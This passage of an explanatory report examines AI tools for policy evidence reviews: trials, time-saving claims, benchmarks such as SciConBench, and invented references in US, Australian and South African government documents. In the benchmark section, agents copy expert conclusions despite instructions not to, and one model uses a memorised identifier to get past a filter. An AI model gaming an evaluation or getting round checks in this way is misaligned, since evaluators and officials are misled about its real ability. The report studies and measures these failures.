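### What four shared references mean

The two reviews cited 38 different studies between them. Sixteen appeared only in the review without AI, 18 only in the AI-assisted one and 4 in both. Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible, with reputable sources and well-known researchers.

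The software explains part of the difference. When the team put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results shared no papers. The researchers' judgement explains another part, since each had to decide which papers mattered most. The trial cannot separate these causes, because it had no second pair in which both people worked by hand. Two people searching so wide a field by hand for two weeks might also have shared only a handful of references.

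The overlap between the two reviews gives a rough estimate of how many relevant studies there were. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting two samples and counting how many fish turn up in both. With lists of 20 and 22 studies and 4 in common, the same method gives 20 × 22 ÷ 4, or about 110 relevant studies, so each review would have used about a fifth of them. The method assumes that both researchers drew at random from the same pool, but their search engines favoured different papers, which raises the estimate, and famous papers were easier for both to find, which lowers it.

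The lists also differed in geography and date. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review (11 of 22) focused on the UK, compared with 4 of the 20 in the other. Eight of the AI-assisted review's studies dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one in the other review. Both lists fitted the inclusion rules, which allowed anything published since 2000 about the UK or a similar country. But the AI-assisted list would have been more useful to a minister interested in British firms, and the other list to a minister interested in recent technology.

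The choice of studies would matter less if both reviews led to the same advice. Each review described six ways in which new technology affects growth and productivity, and the team counted four of these as similar, but some of the matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", the review without AI reported that larger firms can better absorb the cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted one reported that new technology can lower costs, particularly for smaller firms. An advantage for large firms would give a government a reason to subsidise small ones, but that reason is weaker if technology is already cutting small firms' costs.

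The reviews also made different recommendations. One suggested promoting R&D tax relief and an existing management training scheme more effectively, while the other called for more robots in manufacturing. An official who received only one review could not have known that the same brief had also produced a different list of studies and different advice.

Low overlap between reference lists would be a failure in a review of prison visits, where strict rules limit the evidence to nine trials and a complete search should find them all. In a rapid evidence review of a broad topic, every reference list is a sample, and two samples can differ without either reviewer making a mistake. The commissioner can narrow the question until a complete search is possible. Otherwise, the team can search again with a different tool, add what it finds and report whether the conclusions change. Before AI, a second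 search could take another 20 hours or so, and few deadlines allowed for that.

### Pilots in other parts of government

The largest published pilot took place at Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that answers questions from the UK Foreign Office with short reviews, most of them based on six days of desk research. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools in knowledge*, report how ten researchers used three tools on 19 of these reviews between October 2024 and April 2025. They used a chatbot, an AI research assistant and, for only one review, a program for systematic reviews.

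After each product, the researcher commented on the tool's quality, validity, relevance, verifiability and speed. The team coded 34% of the resulting 95 statements as positive, 20% as negative and 46% as mixed. Comments on speed (44% positive, 6% negative) were more favourable than comments on quality (22% positive, 28% negative). The team classed the tools as "ideal" for four of the 19 queries, "superficial" for 11, "tolerable" for one and of no use for three.

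The researchers found the tools most helpful for getting to know a topic and clarifying the question, and least helpful for assessing the quality of sources and for writing. This is partly because they were prohibited from uploading documents and told not to use AI to generate text for the reviews. The pilot is therefore a fair test of what these tools offered a cautious department, but it provides little evidence of how well a model can appraise a paper when given the full text. The team also recorded opinions about speed rather than hours, so its results can't be compared with the 23%.

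The research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in rich countries, and an official might not spot this bias. A ministry that works mostly on poorer countries could miss the local research that would fit best.

Analysts in one central team at the Department for Business and Trade tested the prototype in 2025. One of them said it provided "a solid evidence base within minutes", but the department's announcement includes no timings and no comparison with a review done by hand. A table of relevant papers is also only the start of an evidence base, because the papers have yet to be read.

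England's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funded a better-designed test, described in *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing, 2025). Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave Elicit real policy questions, checked its summaries for accuracy and asked policy teams how useful they were. They also used Elicit to repeat a 2025 study of how to promote physical activity among older, disadvantaged people, which gave them a finished study to compare the new one with. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial had no such comparison. The description contains no results, but the unit put an evaluation of Elicit on the programme of a June 2026 webinar, *Can AI Deliver for Policy Research?* (2026).

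Government use has since grown. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* reports that by September 2026 about 100 people in British departments, including those for health, energy and culture, had piloted Policy Atlas, and that it had supported more than 1,000 searches. Nesta says the tool does weeks of analysis in minutes. Nesta's own assessment of more than 30 obesity policies took specialists two years, including a six-month systematic review. Nesta has not yet shown that the tool's output matches work of that kind. Its early description of the tool, *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*, lists this among the things still to test.

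### Time and money

The figures of minutes and 23% differ mostly because people count different things. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an automated pipeline processed an average of 9,132 records per disease, and extracted data from 395 papers, in 20 hours. The researchers estimated that people would need 385 hours. But the 20 hours are computer time, and the researchers describe the gain as conditional, not as evidence that the software can replace experts.

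Users' estimates are also high. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), all the scientists who used an AI assistant to write a climate assessment thought it had at least doubled their speed, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times faster. They made these estimates afterwards, and no comparison group did the work without AI.

Controlled comparisons that include the human work show smaller gains, but these studies are tiny. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two people screened studies in 44% less time with AI and found more of the relevant ones. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, found that AI saved about eight minutes, or 23%, on data extraction. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved, so the trial could not rule out that AI saved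 no time.

The Behavioural Insights Team's trial had one person on each side, so the whole difference could have come from one of them reading faster or writing better prompts. Its tools are also nearly three years old, and such results go out of date quickly. Avis and colleagues describe two researchers who advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews because most of the papers it listed did not exist. Two years later, the same researchers tested a newer version and strongly recommended it. The 23% is therefore not a sound basis for planning a budget now, but the trial is still useful for showing where the time went and why a quick first draft can mean a long revision.

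A more recent pilot suggests that this pattern partly holds despite the change of tools. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) quotes a research officer at the health department who said they had saved a great deal of time finding evidence from other countries, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This is one user's account, collected by the company that makes the tool, but the company had no incentive to understate the saving.

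Software costs little compared with staff. One of the K4DD tools would have cost £4,500 a year for ten researchers, excluding training. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* cites earlier research in which a full systematic review cost more than $140,000 on average. Most of the remaining cost of an AI-assisted synthesis is therefore the time of the people who check it, which is also the easiest cost to cut.

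Departments have a financial reason to believe the larger figures. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, warned that claims about AI's productivity benefits were already shaping government spending and needed more robust evidence (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). The Behavioural Insights Team also has a connection to the market because Nesta has owned it since 2021, according to PublicTechnology. The trial predates Policy Atlas, and its report described the faults of its own tools in detail, so there is little sign that this connection affected the result. For a new tool, a commissioner can ask the supplier for the total hours per finished review, including checking and revisions, and the hours for a similar review done by hand.

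## Testing whether AI reviews reach the right conclusions

Testers usually check whether an AI review is right by giving the AI a question that experts have already reviewed carefully and comparing the two answers. Most use reviews by Cochrane, which publishes thousands in a standard format. Some tests compare individual steps, such as which studies the tool kept, and others compare the final conclusions. AI has done better than people in the best tests of individual steps, but even the best AI agent has scored below 50% when it had to work out a whole conclusion on its own.

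### How testers score a review

In screening, sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that the tool keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. Sensitivity matters more, because reviewers will exclude irrelevant studies when they read the full texts, but nobody will look again at a relevant study that the tool rejected.

Suppose a search finds 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A tool with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity keeps 95 of the relevant records and 198 of the irrelevant ones (2% of 9,900), so about two-thirds of the records it keeps are irrelevant. Overall accuracy is of little use here, because a tool that rejected every record would be right 99% of the time.

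For extraction, testers check each figure against a reference table and report the share that the tool got right. The table may contain mistakes, so careful testers have disagreements settled by someone who doesn't know which figure came from the tool. For appraisal, they usually report a statistic that measures how closely the tool's judgements match the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement.

Conclusions are harder to score because they are written in prose. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split each conclusion into "atomic facts", statements that contain a single piece of information. A language model then compares the AI's facts with the experts'. Precision measures how much of the AI's conclusion agrees with the expert review, with an extra penalty for contradictions. Recall measures how much of the experts' conclusion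 the AI covered. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low, so a tool cannot score well by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it finds.

- Precision = (supported facts ÷ all AI facts) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all AI facts)
- Recall = expert facts that the AI covered ÷ all expert facts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an AI-assisted synthesis on prison visits contains ten facts. The expert review supports five, doesn't mention four and contradicts one, the claim that visits reduce offending. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the experts' conclusion contains six facts and the synthesis covers three of them, recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.45 × 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.47.

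Suppose the AI had correctly reported that the visits increase offending. It would have six supported facts, no contradictions and four of the six expert facts, which gives an F1 of about 0.63. Correcting a mistake about the number of trials would have raised the score just as much. F1 counts every fact equally, so an official who sees only the score cannot tell whether the AI got the important fact, the effect on offending, wrong.

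### The best results on single steps

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025), which describes otto-SR, a system built at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. Both models are now well out of date. The researchers tested three steps and compared otto-SR with graduate-level reviewers on two of them.

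| Step | Material | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Appraisal | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the checklist | No comparison |

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analysis of all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, starting from 146,276 records. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies in total, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

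The 2025 abstract called this performance "superhuman" and said the work took two days, compared with about 12 years of human labour. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* drops both claims and adds that two people checked every discrepancy. A May 2026 conference version (Cao) restores the claims but does not mention the checking, so it is unclear whether the two days include that human work. The 12 updated reviews show what the software and careful checkers can do together. The screening and extraction figures are better evidence about the software alone, but outsiders could not easily reproduce them because the developers had still not released the tool in 2026, according to UBC Wiki.

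Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reached much less favourable conclusions in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review in *Research Synthesis Methods* of 19 studies that compared generative AI with people. In the median study, AI missed 91% of the relevant studies when searching. In screening, it wrongly excluded 28% of relevant records and wrongly included 10% of irrelevant ones. It made mistakes in 14% of extractions and 27% of judgements about risk of bias, meaning flaws in a study's design that could distort its result. Clark and colleagues recommend against using generative AI to search, and call for human oversight of the other steps. Three of the ten authors work on automation tools for reviews, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against software.

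The tools probably explain much of the difference. The 19 studies all came from the two years before the January 2025 search, and most tested chatbots of that period, while Otto-SR was built for reviews and used somewhat later models. Results also varied widely around the medians, with AI wrongly excluding between 1% and 83% of relevant records. An official should therefore not apply either set of figures to a tool that neither team tested.

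Reviewers also disagree about how accurate AI tools need to be. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, explains how Cochrane set limits for its trial of AI tools, which covers about 15 review updates. The trial drops a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80% or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. The corresponding limits for data extraction are 92% and 97%. Otto-SR's screening would pass, but the human reviewers it outperformed would clear the 80% minimum by less than two percentage points. They may have been weaker than Cochrane's usual reviewers, in which case otto-SR's lead would be smaller in practice.

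### SciConBench: testing the whole task

These figures don't measure whether a tool working alone would reach the right conclusion. Jung and colleagues, at universities in the United States and Brazil, built SciConBench to test that. It contains 9,214 questions based on Cochrane reviews, and the team adds more each month as new reviews come out. A language model turns each review's objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% faithful to the review.

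The main test used the 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the newest tested model's training data ended, so the models could not simply remember the answers. Each agent could search Google, open web pages and search academic papers, and had to write a one-paragraph conclusion.

Agents with web search can find the Cochrane review online and copy its conclusion, and the researchers saw agents do this even when told not to. They therefore added a "clean-room" setting, in which software checks everything the search tools return and removes the Cochrane review, pages that mention Cochrane, and search results dated after the review came out. Agents in this setting had to work from the underlying studies, as the Cochrane reviewers did.

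A check of 150 search results and pages found that the filter had removed every copy of the target reviews, though a few indirect traces, such as news coverage, got through. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorised one review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from a medical database, so the team changed the filter to block that route.

| System | F1 from memory, no search | F1 with open web | F1 in the clean room |
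|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |

The best clean-room score in the main test was 0.337. In September 2026 the team tested seven newer models on a different sample of 185 reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Because the samples differ, the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. Some of the 185 reviews may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard tracks the newest model from each of seven laboratories every month on a fixed set of reviews, so a commissioner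 can check whether the gap has narrowed.

Depending on the tool, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. These figures are alarming, but they partly reflect length. GPT-5.1 with open web access had the highest share, 84.0%, and stated about 54 facts per answer, whereas the Cochrane conclusions had about ten. Only 4.3% of its facts were contradictions, but at that rate nearly any answer of 54 facts will contain one. DR Tulu, a small open model, had the lowest share, 44.8%, but it wrote only about 16 facts per answer and had the lowest F1 of all (0.145). A tool can therefore have fewer conclusions with contradictions simply because it writes less.

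Some of the contradictions would still have changed a decision. In one case, o3-deep-research reported that early open surgery for a bleed in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery. The Cochrane review found that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. In another case, an agent wrote that programmes for obese children under ten led to "modest but clinically meaningful" reductions in body mass index and consistently improved activity and diet. The Cochrane review concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life. A minister who read only the agent's version would see a much stronger case for funding the programmes.

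To see where the mistakes arose, the researchers read 20 randomly chosen logs of agents at work. The agent failed at synthesis in 18 of them, such as by overstating how certain the evidence was or giving an effect size that appeared in none of its sources. It failed at finding or choosing studies in only six. Twenty logs are too few for precise percentages, but better search alone would probably not fix most of the errors.

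### Finding an answer and deriving one

Open web access raised F1 for most systems, and the clean room removed most of that gain. GLM-5.2 scored 0.298 from memory, 0.469 with the open web and 0.320 in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same in the clean room as from memory. Most of the benefit of searching came from finding a conclusion that experts had already written, and very little came from combining studies.

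*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern among agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents reported the latest Cochrane review well when they found it and mostly failed when they did not. Even when they had the review, they tended to word its conclusions too strongly.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, as full texts or abstracts, so the models did not have to search for them. They then asked 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The best model got 62% right. None of the models discounted weak studies as the experts had done, and models designed to reason at length did not reliably do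 better. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might score higher. But the result fits the logs, in which the agents often had the right studies and drew the wrong conclusion.

Departments commission reviews mostly because nobody has recently answered their question, or at least not for their country. The agent then has no finished answer to find, so the clean-room score is the better guide to those cases. The clean room is unrealistic for questions that a recent review already answers, and there the open-web score is the relevant one. An official who asks about a treatment that Cochrane reviewed last month wants the tool to find that review, and blocking it makes a good tool look bad. But that official needs a search engine more than a new review.

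AI tools that found the answer did not always report it correctly either. Jung and colleagues also tested three products used by the public or doctors, all with open web access. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google's AI Overview 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one contradiction of a Cochrane review that the tool could access.

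### How much the low scores prove

SciConBench has no human baseline. A Cochrane review can take more than two years, so the researchers could not ask other experts to redo 268 of them. Instead, they submitted the Cochrane authors' conclusions for 100 of the reviews as if an AI had written them. These scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring method can give a right answer a high score, but not what a second team of experts would score. The two researchers in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial chose mostly different studies, so their conclusions might well have scored poorly when compared with each other.

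The scoring also treats Cochrane's conclusions as correct. Otto-SR found eligible studies that the Cochrane reviewers apparently missed, and in three of 12 reviews the updated analysis changed whether the main result was statistically significant. An agent that reached the updated result would lose marks on SciConBench for contradicting the old one. The main test used only recent reviews, which limits this problem. Jung and colleagues also cite earlier research that found updates seldom changed a Cochrane review's conclusions.

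An agent can also lose marks for a correct finding, because the scorer labels it "not supported" if the Cochrane text doesn't mention it. This lowers the scores of agents that write long answers.

The agent's question is also broader than the review's, because the agent is given a single sentence while Cochrane authors work from detailed inclusion rules. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested chatbots on 20 Cochrane reviews. The chatbots cited 143 studies that Cochrane's authors had considered and excluded, some of which could have been relevant to the broader question the chatbots received.

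The labels are uncertain. Two doctors independently labelled a sample of the facts and agreed on about 69% of the precision labels. Labels from the language model that did the scoring matched each doctor's about as often, so the model is a reasonable substitute for a doctor, but individual scores are quite noisy. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, three automated judges agreed on most points, but their disagreement over one penalty was enough to change which agents the researchers could rank.

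These weaknesses make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.411 and 0.95. The doctors agreed more often on recall (83%), and the recall scores are just as low. In the September test, no model covered half of the experts' facts on average. A human team might also score well below 0.95, but nobody has measured that, so we don't know how far AI is behind people on this task.

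### Why single steps look better than whole reviews

Most research on AI review tools tests one step at a time. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 evaluations published from 2021 to early 2025. About 62% covered title and abstract screening, and 26% covered data extraction. Few tested a tool in a real review.

In a test of a single step, the tool usually starts from material that people have prepared. A screening tool receives the records from an expert's search, and an extraction tool receives studies that experts have chosen. In a full review, mistakes in one step carry over to the next. If a search finds 90% of the relevant studies, screening keeps 95% of those, and extraction gets the key figure right in 93% of the ones kept, only about 80% of the relevant studies reach the analysis with the right figure (0.90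 × 0.95 × 0.93). The effect on the conclusion can be smaller than that loss, because a missing study often makes no difference, but it can also be larger if the missing study is the biggest trial.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, measured a decline of this kind in their own system. Its F1 was 86% for extracting complete results, and it agreed with experts on 80% of judgements about certainty. When it ran the later stages from end to end, its F1 fell to 77%, still almost ten points higher than that of the next best system. This is one of the better results for a longer chain of steps, but the end-to-end test covered only seven reviews.

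The testers may also have adjusted the tool to do well on the test. Clark and colleagues found that researchers often knew the right answers in advance or changed their prompts until the AI did well. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system for screening and extraction, reports that its method was refined using scores from the same records on which its performance was then reported, so its gains may not carry over to a new review. It also warns that an average across included and excluded records can hide how many relevant studies the tool missed.

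The hardest part of a review may be deciding what the studies and figures mean when some are weak and others disagree, a step researchers don't usually test. Otto-SR's developers tested the material for that judgement and the pooled result, but not a written conclusion. In both the SciConBench logs and the test by Polzak and colleagues, many of the failures occurred in judging what the evidence meant. High scores for screening and extraction are therefore good reasons to use AI for those steps, with checks, but they are little evidence that an AI-written conclusion is right.

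Researchers have begun to build tests that cover more of the review process. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 422 published meta-analyses from the Nature group of journals with a pool of papers that includes plausible but ineligible studies. A tool has to reject these near misses, which are much harder to rule out than the thousands of obviously irrelevant records that make specificity look high.

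### From health to social policy

Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine. All but two of the studies that Clark and colleagues found had health settings, and the other two were about information technology. Jung and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for social science or law. Ministers therefore have almost no direct evidence on how well these tools work for questions about prison visits or business grants.

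There are reasons to expect AI reviews to do worse on social policy than on medicine. Medical researchers often run randomised trials and report them in a standard form, whereas evaluations of social programmes vary more in design and many never appear in a journal. In the studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed, AI got 10% to 15% of judgements about bias wrong for randomised trials, but 40% to 56% wrong for observational studies, which social policy often relies on. Polzak and colleagues found that models did worst when the evidence was uncertain and when individual studies disagreed with the overall answer, both of which are common in social policy.

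Some SciConBench results point the other way. Almost every system did worse on reviews of whether a treatment works than on other kinds, such as reviews of people's experiences. AI may therefore answer a policy team's descriptive questions better than its questions about whether a policy works. Only 30 of the 268 reviews were of these other kinds, though, so this finding is tentative. Scores also varied little between medical fields, and the largest group of reviews concerned public health, the field closest to social policy.

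A department can test an AI tool itself by giving it the question from a careful review that its own analysts have finished but not yet published, then comparing the conclusions. Because the answer isn't online, the tool can't copy it. The department should choose the facts that would change its decision before it sees the tool's answer, and check those by hand. SciConBench's main evaluation, which covered eight systems, cost about $3,300 in computing and search fees, so the main expense would be the analysts' time. One review is a small sample, but it could reveal the most serious kind of error, where the tool reports a benefit and the analysts found harm.

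## Checking the sources: invented, misquoted and unreliable studies

Test scores show how well a tool does on average. An official who needs to judge a particular review can check its references. Checking references takes little expertise, and in 2025 and 2026 it exposed serious faults in documents written by or for the American, Australian and South African governments.

### Four questions for each reference

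1. Does the work exist? The checker searches for the exact title and follows the DOI, a permanent code that publishers give to each article. For example, a US commission on children's health cited a paper called "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". When reporters searched for that title, the only result was the commission's own report, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*.
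2. Does it appear where the reference places it? The checker opens the contents page of the journal issue and compares the authors, title, year and page numbers. The same commission cited a study of adolescent anxiety in an issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* that contained no such study. Katherine Keyes, the epidemiologist listed as its first author, told NOTUS that she had not written it.
3. Does it support the claim? The checker finds the passage that the review relies on and compares it with the review's wording.
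4. Does it still stand? A journal may have retracted the work, meaning that it has formally withdrawn it, or later research may have overturned the finding. The 2004 deworming study is real and does report benefits, but an official who relied on it today would also need to know about the 2017 review that found little or none.

People misspell names and copy page numbers wrongly, so a reference with errors may not be fabricated, and the checker has to consider whether it still leads to a real work. A reference with no obvious errors may also be invented. Stellenbosch University (2026) warns its staff and students that invented references are hard to spot because they are often correctly formatted, with real authors and plausible dates.

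Anyone can check whether a cited work exists and where it appeared, usually in a few minutes. Checking whether it supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, because someone has to read at least part of it.

### How many references to check

An official with little time might check a random sample of references. If 5 of the 50 references in a review are invented and the official checks 10, the chance of missing all five is 45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41, or 31%. With 20 checks, it falls to 7%.

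The table shows the chance that a random check of a 50-item list finds no invented references at all.

| Invented references among the 50 | Check 10 | Check 20 | Check 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 21% | 6% |
| 5 | 31% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If an official checks a random 20 of a report's 50 references and finds that all 20 are real, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than six of the 50 are invented.

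Sampling works even less well when a long list contains only a few invented sources. The American report had 522 footnotes, and reporters found seven sources that did not appear to exist. A random check of 20 footnotes would have missed all seven about 76% of the time. An official would have had to check about 180 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It makes sense to check that every reference exists, which software can largely do by looking up titles and DOIs, and to sample only when checking whether sources support the claims. A random sample is not always best for this second check. An official with time to read five papers should pick the ones behind the findings that would change the decision.

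If one reference is invented, the official should send the whole review back. Nobody can have opened that source before citing it, so there is little reason to assume that anyone opened the others.

### Three government documents with invented references

| Document | Invented references | Who found them | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, United States, May 2025 | 7 sources, among 522 footnotes | Reporters at NOTUS | Shown by tags in the links, but officials spoke only of formatting |
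| Deloitte's report for the employment department, Australia, July 2025 | At least 3 works, plus a real article under a false title | An academic, who alerted a journalist | Admitted by Deloitte |
| Draft National AI Policy, South Africa, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 references | The civil rights group Article One and the news site News24 | Admitted for editing, and suspected as the source of the references |

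A commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote the MAHA report on the causes of chronic disease in children. The Washington Post analysed its footnotes in an article that the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. Some links also contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves behind, which shows that somebody used an OpenAI tool to collect some of the sources. The tags do not show that the tool invented the seven missing sources or wrote the argument.

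The White House press secretary called the problems "formatting issues". Officials replaced all seven references and removed the tags, mostly within a day. They had marked earlier corrections in the text but stopped as reporters found more errors, according to a second article by NOTUS. Reporters could still see the changes because The Washington Post had a copy of an early version and a public web archive had saved others. Lynch (2025), a Democrat on the House oversight committee, wrote to Kennedy about the citations four days after the first article, but the administration stood by the report's substance.

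The Australian case concerned Deloitte's review of the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare recipients. The department released its correspondence under freedom of information law (DEWR (2025) is the main file), so the events are unusually well documented. Two of the invented works were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar. She had written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles, but not the two books that Deloitte cited. One of the invented books appeared on five pages of the report.

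In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained how this had happened. The employment department had agreed that the team could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also gave AI tools its complete source list and used them to complete its draft citations in the required style. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others. The team had also used AI to shorten its summary of a Federal Court case, and Deloitte later had to correct that summary too.

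Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department denied this, saying that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", while maintaining that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on legal scholarship, but the department had warned that the errors could also undermine the credibility of the recommendations.

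The department also had an early hint. Three days before the final report was due, an official told Deloitte about broken links in two footnotes but listed them as formatting issues, according to another set of released emails (DEWR, 2025). A dead link is a good reason to look for the source, though it doesn't prove that the source is invented, because web pages move.

South Africa's government published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it. Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April, and News24 reported at about the same time that the draft cited invented sources. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The formal withdrawal followed in June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft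 AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged that they had used ChatGPT to edit the document. But the department's director-general told members of parliament that the references came from a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish as background material, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had been copied from that document into the policy, she would not confirm it, because the investigation was still under way. If they were, the department had copied references without opening the sources, which people did long before AI.

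MPs doubted that two officials could be responsible for a failure that several stages of approval had missed. Malatsi admitted that the ministry "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", as ITWeb reported. The department has since appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts to examine the evidence and references in the new draft. The draft was due for publication in January 2027, but Whitehead (2026) reports a further delay in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. The six bad references will therefore have delayed the policy by at least ten months.

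Another South African department had a similar problem in the same weeks. Home Affairs suspended two officials after AI hallucinations (plausible material invented by a language model) were found in the reference list of a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. Cabinet had approved that document as well (TechCentral, 2026).

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often government documents contain invented references, since they include only the ones that somebody caught. In all three documents in the table, outsiders found the invented references after publication, which they could do because the documents and their reference lists were public. Outsiders don't read a policy team's internal briefings, so any invented references in them will probably stay there unless the department checks for them itself.

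### Why invention has become rarer

A language model that cannot search writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. For a paper on overprescribing asthma drugs to children, the likely words include the name of a specialist in the subject and a journal that publishes such work. This is why the invented references were so believable. Keyes does study adolescent mental health, and Harold Farber, the supposed author of the asthma paper, had published similar research.

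Tools that search have less need to guess, because they can copy a paper's details from a record they have found. This probably helps to explain why Haman and Školník advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews in 2024 but recommended it in 2025. In their first test, two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. In the second, they used its Deep Research feature, which searches the web and reads pages before answering, and it was very effective at finding real and influential papers, as Avis and colleagues recount.

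The underlying model had also improved between the two tests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from searching, and it covers only one product. Stellenbosch University cites studies in which AI tools made referencing errors in roughly 30% to 90% of cases. That range is too wide to help anyone choose a tool, and its upper end would be a poor guide to the error rates of tools that search.

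A team that does all its research by hand can still publish fabricated citations if it then asks a chatbot to tidy the reference list. Deloitte's team had a complete list of its sources but ended up citing books that did not exist, because it asked a model to complete the citations. The South African officials used ChatGPT for editing. Both tasks can seem clerical, so a team might not think to check the references again afterwards. The audit should come after the last edit, on the version that the minister will read.

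Departments may also be using older tools than they realise. The software Deloitte's team used on the citations in 2025 included a tool built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

When officials corrected the MAHA report, they edited or replaced at least 18 citations, and they replaced the seven invented sources with real studies or news articles. But several of the new references did not support the claims they were cited for. The original report had cited a real review to argue that therapy works as well as or better than psychiatric drugs for children, although that review did not cover therapy. Officials replaced it with an overview by Pim Cuijpers, a psychologist in Amsterdam, who told NOTUS that the overview dealt with adults and could not be used for adolescents.

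The invented asthma paper was the source cited for a claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild cases. Officials replaced it with a real study by Farber and changed the text to say only that there was evidence of overprescribing. That was an improvement, but Farber's study covered a single insurance programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015, and he had already told reporters that it could not support a national conclusion.

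Most of these errors involve a mismatch in one detail, which a checker can find quickly by comparing who was studied, where and when, and what the researchers measured.

| Detail to compare | What the document claimed | What the source covered |
|---|---|---|
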